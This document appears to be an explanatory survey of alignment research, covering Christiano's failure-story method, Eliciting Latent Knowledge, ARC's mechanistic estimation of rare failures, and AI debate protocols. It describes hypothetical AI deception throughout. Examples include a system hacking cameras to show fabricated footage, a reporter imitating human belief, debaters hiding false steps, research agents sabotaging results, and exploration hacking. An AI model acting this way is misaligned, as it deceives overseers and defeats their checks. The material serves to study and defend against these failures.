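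Certificates of this kind are harder to apply to text, where changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into an injurious one. A proof that a classifier gives all similar sentences the same label would then show that it mislabels some of them. Ziegler and colleagues instead let their adversaries change a story as much as they liked, and gave up any prospect of a proof. Language-model defences tested only against known attacks have generally held up poorly against new ones. Greater ability alone may not solve the problem, since *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that even superhuman game-playing systems are highly vulnerable to an adversary.

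## Christiano's search for failure stories and the research that followed

In 2021 Paul Christiano described a standard for alignment methods that, unlike verification, does not need an exact specification of bad behaviour. He would keep revising a method until nobody could tell a *failure story* about it, a concrete and plausible account of how the method leads to a badly misaligned system. By "badly misaligned" he meant that the system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

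Most alignment techniques work only if neural networks learn and generalise in particular ways. Christiano wanted one that would work regardless of how they learn and generalise. He admitted that this might be impossible, but thought the higher standard would make research easier in some respects. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can consider simple, extreme cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too. A method that works in many such cases may also work for future AI systems that nobody can yet describe.

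### Proposing and breaking algorithms

Christiano's method is a loop:

1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system, or costs too much to compete with ordinary training.
3. Add detail to the story. If the details contradict one another or known facts, drop the story and look for another.
4. If the story survives, repair or replace the algorithm, or add an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out.

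Without the cost condition, a developer could meet the standard with a system too weak or too expensive to use. Christiano was willing to add the assumption that people with aligned AI systems can copy any strategy a misaligned system might use to gain influence.

One reader recognised the loop as a counterexample-guided search, a technique from research on programming languages. The aim is to find a method that is safe in every plausible world, but there are too many to check. The search keeps a short list of worlds in which earlier proposals failed. It finds a method that is safe in all of them, looks for a new world in which that method fails, and adds that world to the list.

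Christiano named two "victory conditions". The first is finding a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, at which point developers should build and test it. The second is finding a general story about why alignment might be impossible, based on the failure stories for particular algorithms. Such a story would at least show what further assumptions any working method needs.

Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25 to 50 per cent. The chance of finding one that is safe is lower, since people may fail to think of the story in which it fails. He expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, but not a proof of safety. He expected the practical work after that to take far more effort than the theory. For example, a theorist might show that aligned training takes only a bounded multiple of the resources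 used in ordinary training, but it would take experiments to find out whether the multiple is 1.01 or 101. He thought it about as likely that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he recommended working on theory and experiments at the same time.

### Three proposals and the stories that broke them

Christiano started from a simple method that uses human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating.

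If the predictive model represents the world more accurately than the raters understand it, some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people cannot see. The system could use that influence to take control of the cameras and show fabricated footage. Because this footage can look better than any real future, a search for the highest rating favours such plans. As a concrete example, Christiano imagined the system changing configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, then sending a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. He thought something like this was likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with known facts.

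*Iterated amplification* gives the raters AI assistants that can point out consequences the raters have missed. Developers train each generation of assistants with help from the one before. Debate between AI systems is a related proposal.

The failure story for this family concerns knowledge that nobody can divide into checkable pieces. Suppose gradient descent finds a model of physics by fitting a vast number of videos. The model also predicts events that no camera records, such as what code is running on a particular computer. Finding the model took far more computation than the system can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in the network, so an assistant cannot repeat the work step by step. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind those who use it, but anyone who uses it may get a plan in which computers out of view take over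 the cameras, and their assistants have no way to warn them.

A reader gave a simpler version, in which a system learns a language from a large amount of text and seeks power only when working in that language. Overseers who cannot read the language may not notice, even with assistants. Another reader recalled that people had raised translation as a hard case years earlier, and asked what had changed to make Christiano look for a different algorithm. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some failure story about iterated amplification, but until mid-2017 he had thought it might work without many big changes. So in practice he did not drop a proposal as soon as there was a failure story about it.

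Christiano next proposed *imitative generalization*, which involves searching for a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with assistants' help. The model has to seem plausible to people and let them predict the videos themselves. People should also be able to tell from it whether someone has taken over the cameras.

In this failure story, the best predictions come from simulating individual atoms, and the videos can be read directly from the simulated memory of the computer that stores them. A description of the atoms and that memory is then enough to predict every pixel, without any mention of cameras or burglars. Adding a definition of a hacked camera in terms of atoms, for example, would make the description longer, and so less plausible to begin with, without improving any prediction. If the search scores a description by its length plus the bits needed to correct its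 errors, a 10,000-bit definition worsens the score by 10,000. The search therefore leaves it out, and people get a model that predicts every pixel but does not answer the question they care about.

Christiano then noticed that this story was impossible as he had told it. The simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, and no computer can simulate itself and its surroundings down to the atom. A real system has to approximate some parts of the world, so Christiano rebuilt the story around such a system. Its approximate concepts might still be more detailed than human ones, or foreign to people. Statements that connect them to human concepts would again lengthen the description without improving the predictions. He judged that the revised story could probably happen and went back to repairing or replacing imitative generalization.

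### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, isolates a difficulty common to these stories. The AI system contains information that its overseers lack, and the overseers need a way to extract it.

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose forecast people like best. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the predictor's internal state may show that the diamond is gone. Developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

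The reporter could learn to translate the predictor's internal state into a true answer. It could also learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that answer instead. The report calls these two possible reporters the direct translator and the human simulator.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
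| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people cannot supply the right label. If such a case gets into the training data, the fooled labeller writes "yes", and training penalises the translator for giving the true answer.

One attempted repair is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, which is presumably complicated, so the penalty should favour the translator. The counterexample is a predictor organised so differently from human thought that translating its internal state is even more complicated. If a good enough model of a person takes a million parameters and the translation takes ten million, the penalty favours the simulator.

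The repair works if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, but a worst-case method must also work when they are not. The counterexample does not show whether real networks would learn the simulator.

### Objections to the method

Many people doubted that stories about such simple systems could be useful, since no real neural network will simulate every atom or apply a fixed list of logical rules. Christiano agreed that real networks will be messier. But he had seen no alignment proposal that works because a model is messy, so he doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. He also said that a larger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but less likely to have that property in every part. One reader worried instead that a solution would work on the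 toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano replied that researchers were still far from an algorithm that passes all the toy cases.

The standard of plausibility is harder to defend. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on some graph can write down the graph, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. One reader argued that a single story defeats every proposal. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and the circumstance then arises. Christiano said that he often starts from such a story, but then asks what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why together they lead the model to kill someone. He treats a story as plausible until he finds a contradiction, and stops adding detail after a limited number of attempts. He accepted that this takes judgement, and the reader still did not feel able to apply the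 method. The method therefore depends heavily on who uses it, and two careful people could disagree about whether a proposal has failed.

Another reader thought alignment researchers are too reluctant to add assumptions. Machine learning researchers usually assume nothing about the function to be learned. For an agent, that function describes how its surroundings behave, so this practice rules out even the assumption that a powerful body oversees the agent. The reader's proposals include safety devices, together with an assumption that the agent is very unlikely to wrongly predict that a plan to remove those devices would leave them untouched and produce excellent results. Experiments could support this assumption, but it would not exclude Christiano's story about human feedback, because there the system predicts the video correctly and the video itself is false.

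Christiano compared his method to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. One reader asked why this comparison did not make him much more pessimistic, and what he would do if nobody could be confident in the definitions and proofs. Christiano wasn't sure. In his experience, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, including those with security proofs, and the weaknesses remain because few people give security much priority. He also doubted the analogy, since alignment seems more about not creating an adversary than about defending against one. He said he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

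This disagreement matters because Christiano would count years of unsuccessful searching for a failure story as evidence that a method works. That evidence is strong only if theorists usually foresee the attacks that later succeed.

Critics also questioned his odds. Christiano had called bad misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable. One critic replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet people can safely bet that a new bridge will stand. The reply was that somebody can sketch a bridge that stands, whereas nobody can yet sketch an aligned system. Christiano preferred to compare misalignment to insecure software, which is also the default in a sense but results from avoidable mistakes. He acknowledged that his 50 per cent came mostly from optimistic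 intuitions, including that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear reason why none exists. He said the main weakness of that argument is that the alignment problem is much less precisely stated than the problems the argument usually applies to.

### Estimating failures without trusting samples

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was leading it again. He also joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). ARC's researchers now try to calculate from a model's weights how often the model will fail.

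The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why adversarial training needs such a calculation. Suppose developers have a detector C that returns 1 if the output of a model M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to minimise E[C(M(x))], the probability that M causes a catastrophe on an input x. Estimating this from random inputs is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare.

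Knowing the model's structure can make the probability of a rare catastrophe easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from analyzing the model that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Estimating it by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. A capable model might still fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

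ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. It concerns an estimator that receives a network's parameters θ, a piece of advice π about the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. The advice may be at most a constant factor longer than θ. The principle has three requirements:

- The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε²·Var(M(x)), which is the error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
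- It is *mechanistic*. It deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that the inputs it has not tried resemble those it has.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and advice that simply contains the answer would meet the other requirements. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input c, chosen at random, and requiring good estimates on average over c, which makes for far too many answers to write down in advance.

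The principle requires mechanistic estimates only to match sampling, because part of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. For example, the output might depend on only ten of the input's bits and be effectively random for each of the 1,024 combinations. The advice can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. ARC expects mechanistic estimates to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure.

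### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer's personal view of the work, illustrates the idea with the question of what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2·2·3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ over these numbers.

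Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 480 with an even number of factors and 520 with an odd number. If each even count scores +1 and each odd count scores −1, the sampling estimate is the average score, (480 − 520)/1,000 = −0.04. This estimate relies on the billion unchecked numbers resembling the thousand checked ones.

A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that λ is equally often 1 and −1, and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. The estimate before any checking is therefore 0. Each number checked changes only its own contribution to the average, so after 1,000 checks the estimate is −40/2^30, or about −0.00000004. The estimator may check numbers at random, as long as it doesn't use the results to infer anything about the rest.

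If the values of λ behave like independent coin tosses, S is typically about 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, in size. The mechanistic estimate is then wrong by about that much, whereas an average of 1,000 samples is typically wrong by about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that λ is equally often 1 and −1 in the long run, but not that its values are independent in the required sense. Winer notes that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

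The same caution can produce a terrible estimate if the starting assumptions are false. *Competing with sampling* describes a function of n bits that a simple argument suggests is 0 on average. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Without an explanation, it must give an estimate of 100/2^n, which is almost 0, whereas a sampling estimator gives 1. If the function is always 1, the sampling estimate is correct. ARC holds that a short explanation must then exist, and that the estimator will do well once given it as advice.

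### Results for random networks

ARC has met its standard for one kind of neural network. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights. They use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

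Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. These statistics, called cumulants, begin with means, variances and covariances, and continue with higher-order measures of how far a distribution departs from the normal curve. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width (the number of units in each layer). Each further order therefore divides the error by about n in wide networks, ignoring constants, but can make the estimate worse in narrow ones.

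To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers, for polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and for ε² no larger than about 1/n².

They compared the method with sampling on ReLU networks with a width of 256, allowing each the same amount of arithmetic. The method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the version with fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has tried to make the code fast.

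The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability of exceeding 3, which was small. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical relative error was below 30 per cent. Drawing 5,695 samples would produce such an event only about 1 per cent of the time, so sampling would nearly always estimate the probability as zero.

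Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, developers can also train a network to minimise it. Wu and colleagues trained a small network in this way to imitate a slightly larger random one. The method worked but was a little less efficient than ordinary training. The eventual aim is to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in its training data.

ARC has used related methods on other random problems, including random logical formulas in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on the algorithms for MLPs and offers at least $100,000 in prizes. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks to zero.

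### Why trained networks are harder

These are average-case results about random weights. Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, and cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important in a trained one. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models that remain uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters.

A worst-case result that uses only the finished weights is probably impossible. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of rewriting any program, including a neural network, so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could learn anything from the new code except what it outputs for each input. If an obfuscated network misbehaved on one input in 2^100, studying its weights would reveal no more than running it would, and someone running it would almost certainly never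 try the bad input.

The matching sampling principle does not conflict with this, because it claims only that suitable advice exists. Finding the advice is the difficult part, so ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* states a version of the principle for this purpose. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that observes the training, takes about as long, and produces the advice. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

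Winer describes the plan as an attempt to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones. For example, a sequence of 1,000 bits with 900 ones is a very bad case for an estimator that assumes the bits came from a fair coin. If the estimator is also given advice that the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, the same sequence becomes typical. ARC similarly hopes to describe a structured distribution from which a trained network's weights look like a random draw.

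Winer's example of a large structured object is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights, so a short program can describe them. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so the advice might need to contain a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the idea of a structured distribution does not work quite as stated. A network might first run its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the advice would then have to describe the result instead of the weights.

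The estimator also has to rely on advice it may be unable to verify. Suppose training tried many random sets of weights and kept one with an unusually high failure rate. The explaining algorithm could output this fact, but not a short proof of it. The approach is therefore much more useful to developers who observe their own training run than to someone who receives finished weights from a stranger.

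ARC has begun with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained. By late 2025, its researchers believed they could learn the necessary advice during training, but they had not finished the algorithm that would use it.

### What is still missing

Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it as advice. He says that solving some simple examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

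The theorems also assume a known distribution of inputs, whereas developers know what people ask a chatbot only from examples. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs by sampling because, although training may have optimised the model to fool its developers, nothing has optimised the world to do so, unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data. Winer thinks this problem has become a series of bounded technical questions, but ARC has spent very little time on them.

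The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, to use as the training objective. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's research and expects it will be years before anyone can test solutions.

Finally, ARC would like a way to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. Such a method could tell whether the world looks good because it is good or because someone has hacked the cameras, as happens at the end of Christiano's first failure story. Winer cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

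In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

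He still considers this worth pursuing, because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

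## Debate between AI systems and the arguments that broke it

People who rate an AI system's plan may miss consequences that the system can predict, as happens in Christiano's first failure story. Debate is a training method that rewards a second AI system for pointing out those consequences. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets it up as a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

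Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, not compare everything about the two places. Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

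### Perfect players and a perfect judge

In theory, debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to work through. Suppose Alice says that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and these two counts must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check the additions and test that one number. For a range up to 2^100, about a hundred rounds are enough, although nobody could test all the numbers one by one.

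Irving and colleagues' general theorem shows that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a proposed solution, with no opponent to attack it, covers the class NP, which is probably much smaller.

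The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know the true count in each half to tell where Alice is lying. The theorem also assumes that the judge always decides the last point correctly. The same paper presents the theorem as an analogy and raises the concern that a person who already believes a false statement may go on believing it whatever Bob says.

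The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. A neural network acted as judge and saw only a few pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns choosing. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to commit to one lie in advance, even though the liar could use the best of nine possible lies. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment did not test false arguments.

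### One false step in a hundred

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. Dishonest debaters could win by being vague and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. To stop this, the researchers designed cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater that has not seen the later part of the debate answers questions about what an earlier statement meant. But they found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which.

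Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a hundred steps, one of which is false. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that the answer is false, but Bob can only say that any particular step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A judge who checks five steps at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 90 for a 90 per cent chance. If half of all such arguments are honest, passing five checks raises the probability that this one is honest from 50 to only 51.3 per cent.

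The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw. Even when Alice gives an honest argument of a hundred true steps, a dishonest Bob can object that there is probably a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where. An honest Bob would say the same about a flawed argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart from the debate alone.

Such arguments are easy to construct. To argue for the false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She can split each of them in the same way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which.

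Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. For comparison, they also wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single point to favour the honest side.

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is misleading in this way. Barnes replied that the debater's reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend before a judge. For example, an expert may distrust an approach to a physics problem only because similar approaches have turned out messy before.

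The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the false step. But the counterexample shows that the theorem's conclusion need not hold for debaters with limited computing power, even very capable ones. Random checks still work on arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 30 of the hundred steps are false, five random checks will find a false step 84 per cent of the time when the conclusion is false.

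### Writing out every step

A hidden flaw is no protection if Bob can check every step himself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a protocol on this idea:

1. Alice gives an answer and writes out the whole argument for it, step by step.
2. Bob goes through the argument and names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

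In the example, Bob checks a hundred steps and the judge checks one. By the theorem, the honest side can always win an argument of T steps with computing time proportional to T·log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. "Doubly efficient" means both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts in a reasonable time.

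The new assumption is that there is a complete argument that a person could check step by step and that is short enough for Alice to write down. But a model may reach an answer quickly by methods that have no short equivalent in human terms. If the model takes 1,000 steps and the human version takes the square of that number, Alice has to write a million steps. If the human version takes the tenth power, she has to write 10^30. The debaters must also be able to predict very accurately how a person would judge each step.

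People often disagree about a step, so in a second version of the protocol Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. The debaters then settle the answer with a random number that both help generate, so neither controls it. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he can stop the debate at that step, and the judge estimates the correct probability by asking people repeatedly. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

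Small errors can add up in this version. If every step of a thousand-step argument is certain but Alice gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent, no single estimate looks wrong, yet the probability that all the steps hold falls to 37 per cent. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K·δ.

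The number of human judgements grows as K². K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves nothing. Even for K = 1, the constants in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol imply about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, a number that does not grow with the length of the argument.

A follow-up, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols that address the same kind of problem but need only one AI system to make the argument.

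### Making Alice find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that explore only a small part of a long argument. Instead of requiring Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument, they ask him how likely each part is to be true and require Alice to find a mistake in his estimates:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
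2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the question than he gave before, Alice wins an amount proportional to the difference. She loses it if she had the direction wrong.
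5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After d levels, a human judge answers the last question, and Bob's probability for it is scored against that answer in the same way.

If an argument has a hundred steps and one hidden falsehood, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a step at random, says that 99 per cent is too low, and sends it to the judge. She gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know which step is false.

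Alice also receives a reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's opening probability. An honest Alice must be able to earn this reward even if Bob lies. The stakes therefore grow by a fixed factor s at each level, so that when an inconsistency exposes Bob, his loss exceeds all his earlier gains.

This works only if the argument is *stable*. Suppose each true answer to a subclaim is changed to a wrong one with probability at most e. The argument is stable with constant s if its conclusion then becomes wrong with probability at most s·e, however the errors are correlated. This is a form of graceful degradation, where s is the slope of the error bound.

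The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are discredited, each favourable study has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so s is 4.

A mathematical proof in which all hundred steps must hold is much less stable. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion fails every time, so s is 100. A dishonest Bob can therefore give the same estimates for a correct proof that an honest Bob gives for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might instead give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims and use debate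 for the rest.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/s^(d+1) against any Bob. And for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her expected earnings to

P(Alice is right)/s^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that he can reduce by using more computing power. The second part holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or obfuscated. Instability can therefore prevent a true answer from winning, but it does not help a false one.

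Suppose Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds, and neither could gain more than α by changing strategy. If α and the shares of questions without a stable or answerable argument are all below ε/s^(d+1), Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. For s = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees that she is right more than 95 per cent of the time, but it requires α and the shares to each be below about 0.00004.

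In the proof, Bob's computation grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so Alice must split each question into only a few parts. The proof also constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

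The first preprint's main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here. One reader admired the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are an obstacle.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it will be used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It addresses the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a report and is then reset. A checking model debates the report several times,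 and the company uses the report only if it passes every time.

The argument depends on four main assumptions:

- Neither debater holds back strategies that would have earned it more. A model might do this, which the paper calls *exploration hacking*, to stop training from reinforcing them.
- The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, which for prover-estimator debate also means that enough questions have stable arguments.
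- The human judges, and any model that imitates them, answer the final questions correctly often enough.
- The setting is low-stakes, so that no small number of bad actions can do unacceptable harm.

If the first three assumptions hold, training should produce an agent that is wrong in only a small fraction of cases. Debate on the agent's actions continues during deployment, and regular retraining is meant to keep the error rate low as the agent's work changes.

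This argument doesn't extend to high-stakes settings because it limits only how often the agent errs. Retraining corrects a mistake after the agent has made it, which is too late if the first one is catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as the worst action available, as if the agent were saving its errors for sabotage, and ask how many bad actions sabotage would take.

Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent then averages one error per run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run is about one in ten million. But an agent that concentrated its errors could make ten in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average. The safety case must therefore include evidence that runs cannot coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the data centre.

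Checking the report repeatedly has a similar weakness. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five in a row. But a falsehood that human judges consistently miss would pass all five.

### When an assumption fails by a little

The table shows what is known about small failures. In it, α is the most either debater could gain by changing strategy, and ρ is the most harm one decision can do.

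| Small failure | Possible effect | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each human answer's probability shifts by at most δ | The conclusion's probability shifts by less than K·δ | Yes, for K-Lipschitz arguments |
| Judges are consistently wrong on a few questions | Debaters may steer towards those questions | None |
| Debaters leave good strategies unexplored | The error rate rises by up to 2α·s^(d+1) | Only if α is known |
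| Training stops early | The same | Only if α is known |
| Some questions lack a stable argument | True answers may lose | Yes, on what false answers can earn |
| The trained agent errs in a fraction ε′ of cases | Average loss of the order of ρ·ε′ per decision | Yes, useful only if ρ is small |

The first two rows describe different kinds of bad judge. The Lipschitz bound depends on the largest shift in any answer. A judge who is right on 99 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest has a shift of 1 there, so the bound gives no useful limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper lists this case as an open problem. It matters because the debaters choose what to ask, so a judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of all possible questions could be wrong about every question on which a debate ends.

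Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out during training, but not systematic ones. They do not know what level of systematic error would be acceptable. They suggest measuring judges' accuracy on questions with known answers, although accuracy on mathematics questions, for example, may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify.

In the prover-estimator theorem, α accounts for both unexplored strategies and unfinished training. With s = 4 and d = 3, the bound on the error rate grows by 512α, so an α of 0.0001 can add about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and an α of 0.002 makes the bound useless. Nobody knows how to calculate α for a trained network. Training may look finished because rewards have stopped rising, even though a debater has never tried its best objection.

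One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly drops, Bob probably wasn't missing much, but this doesn't prove it, since he could still be holding back. Exploration remains a major gap in the sketch, and there is no proof that ordinary training reaches the required equilibrium in a realistic time.

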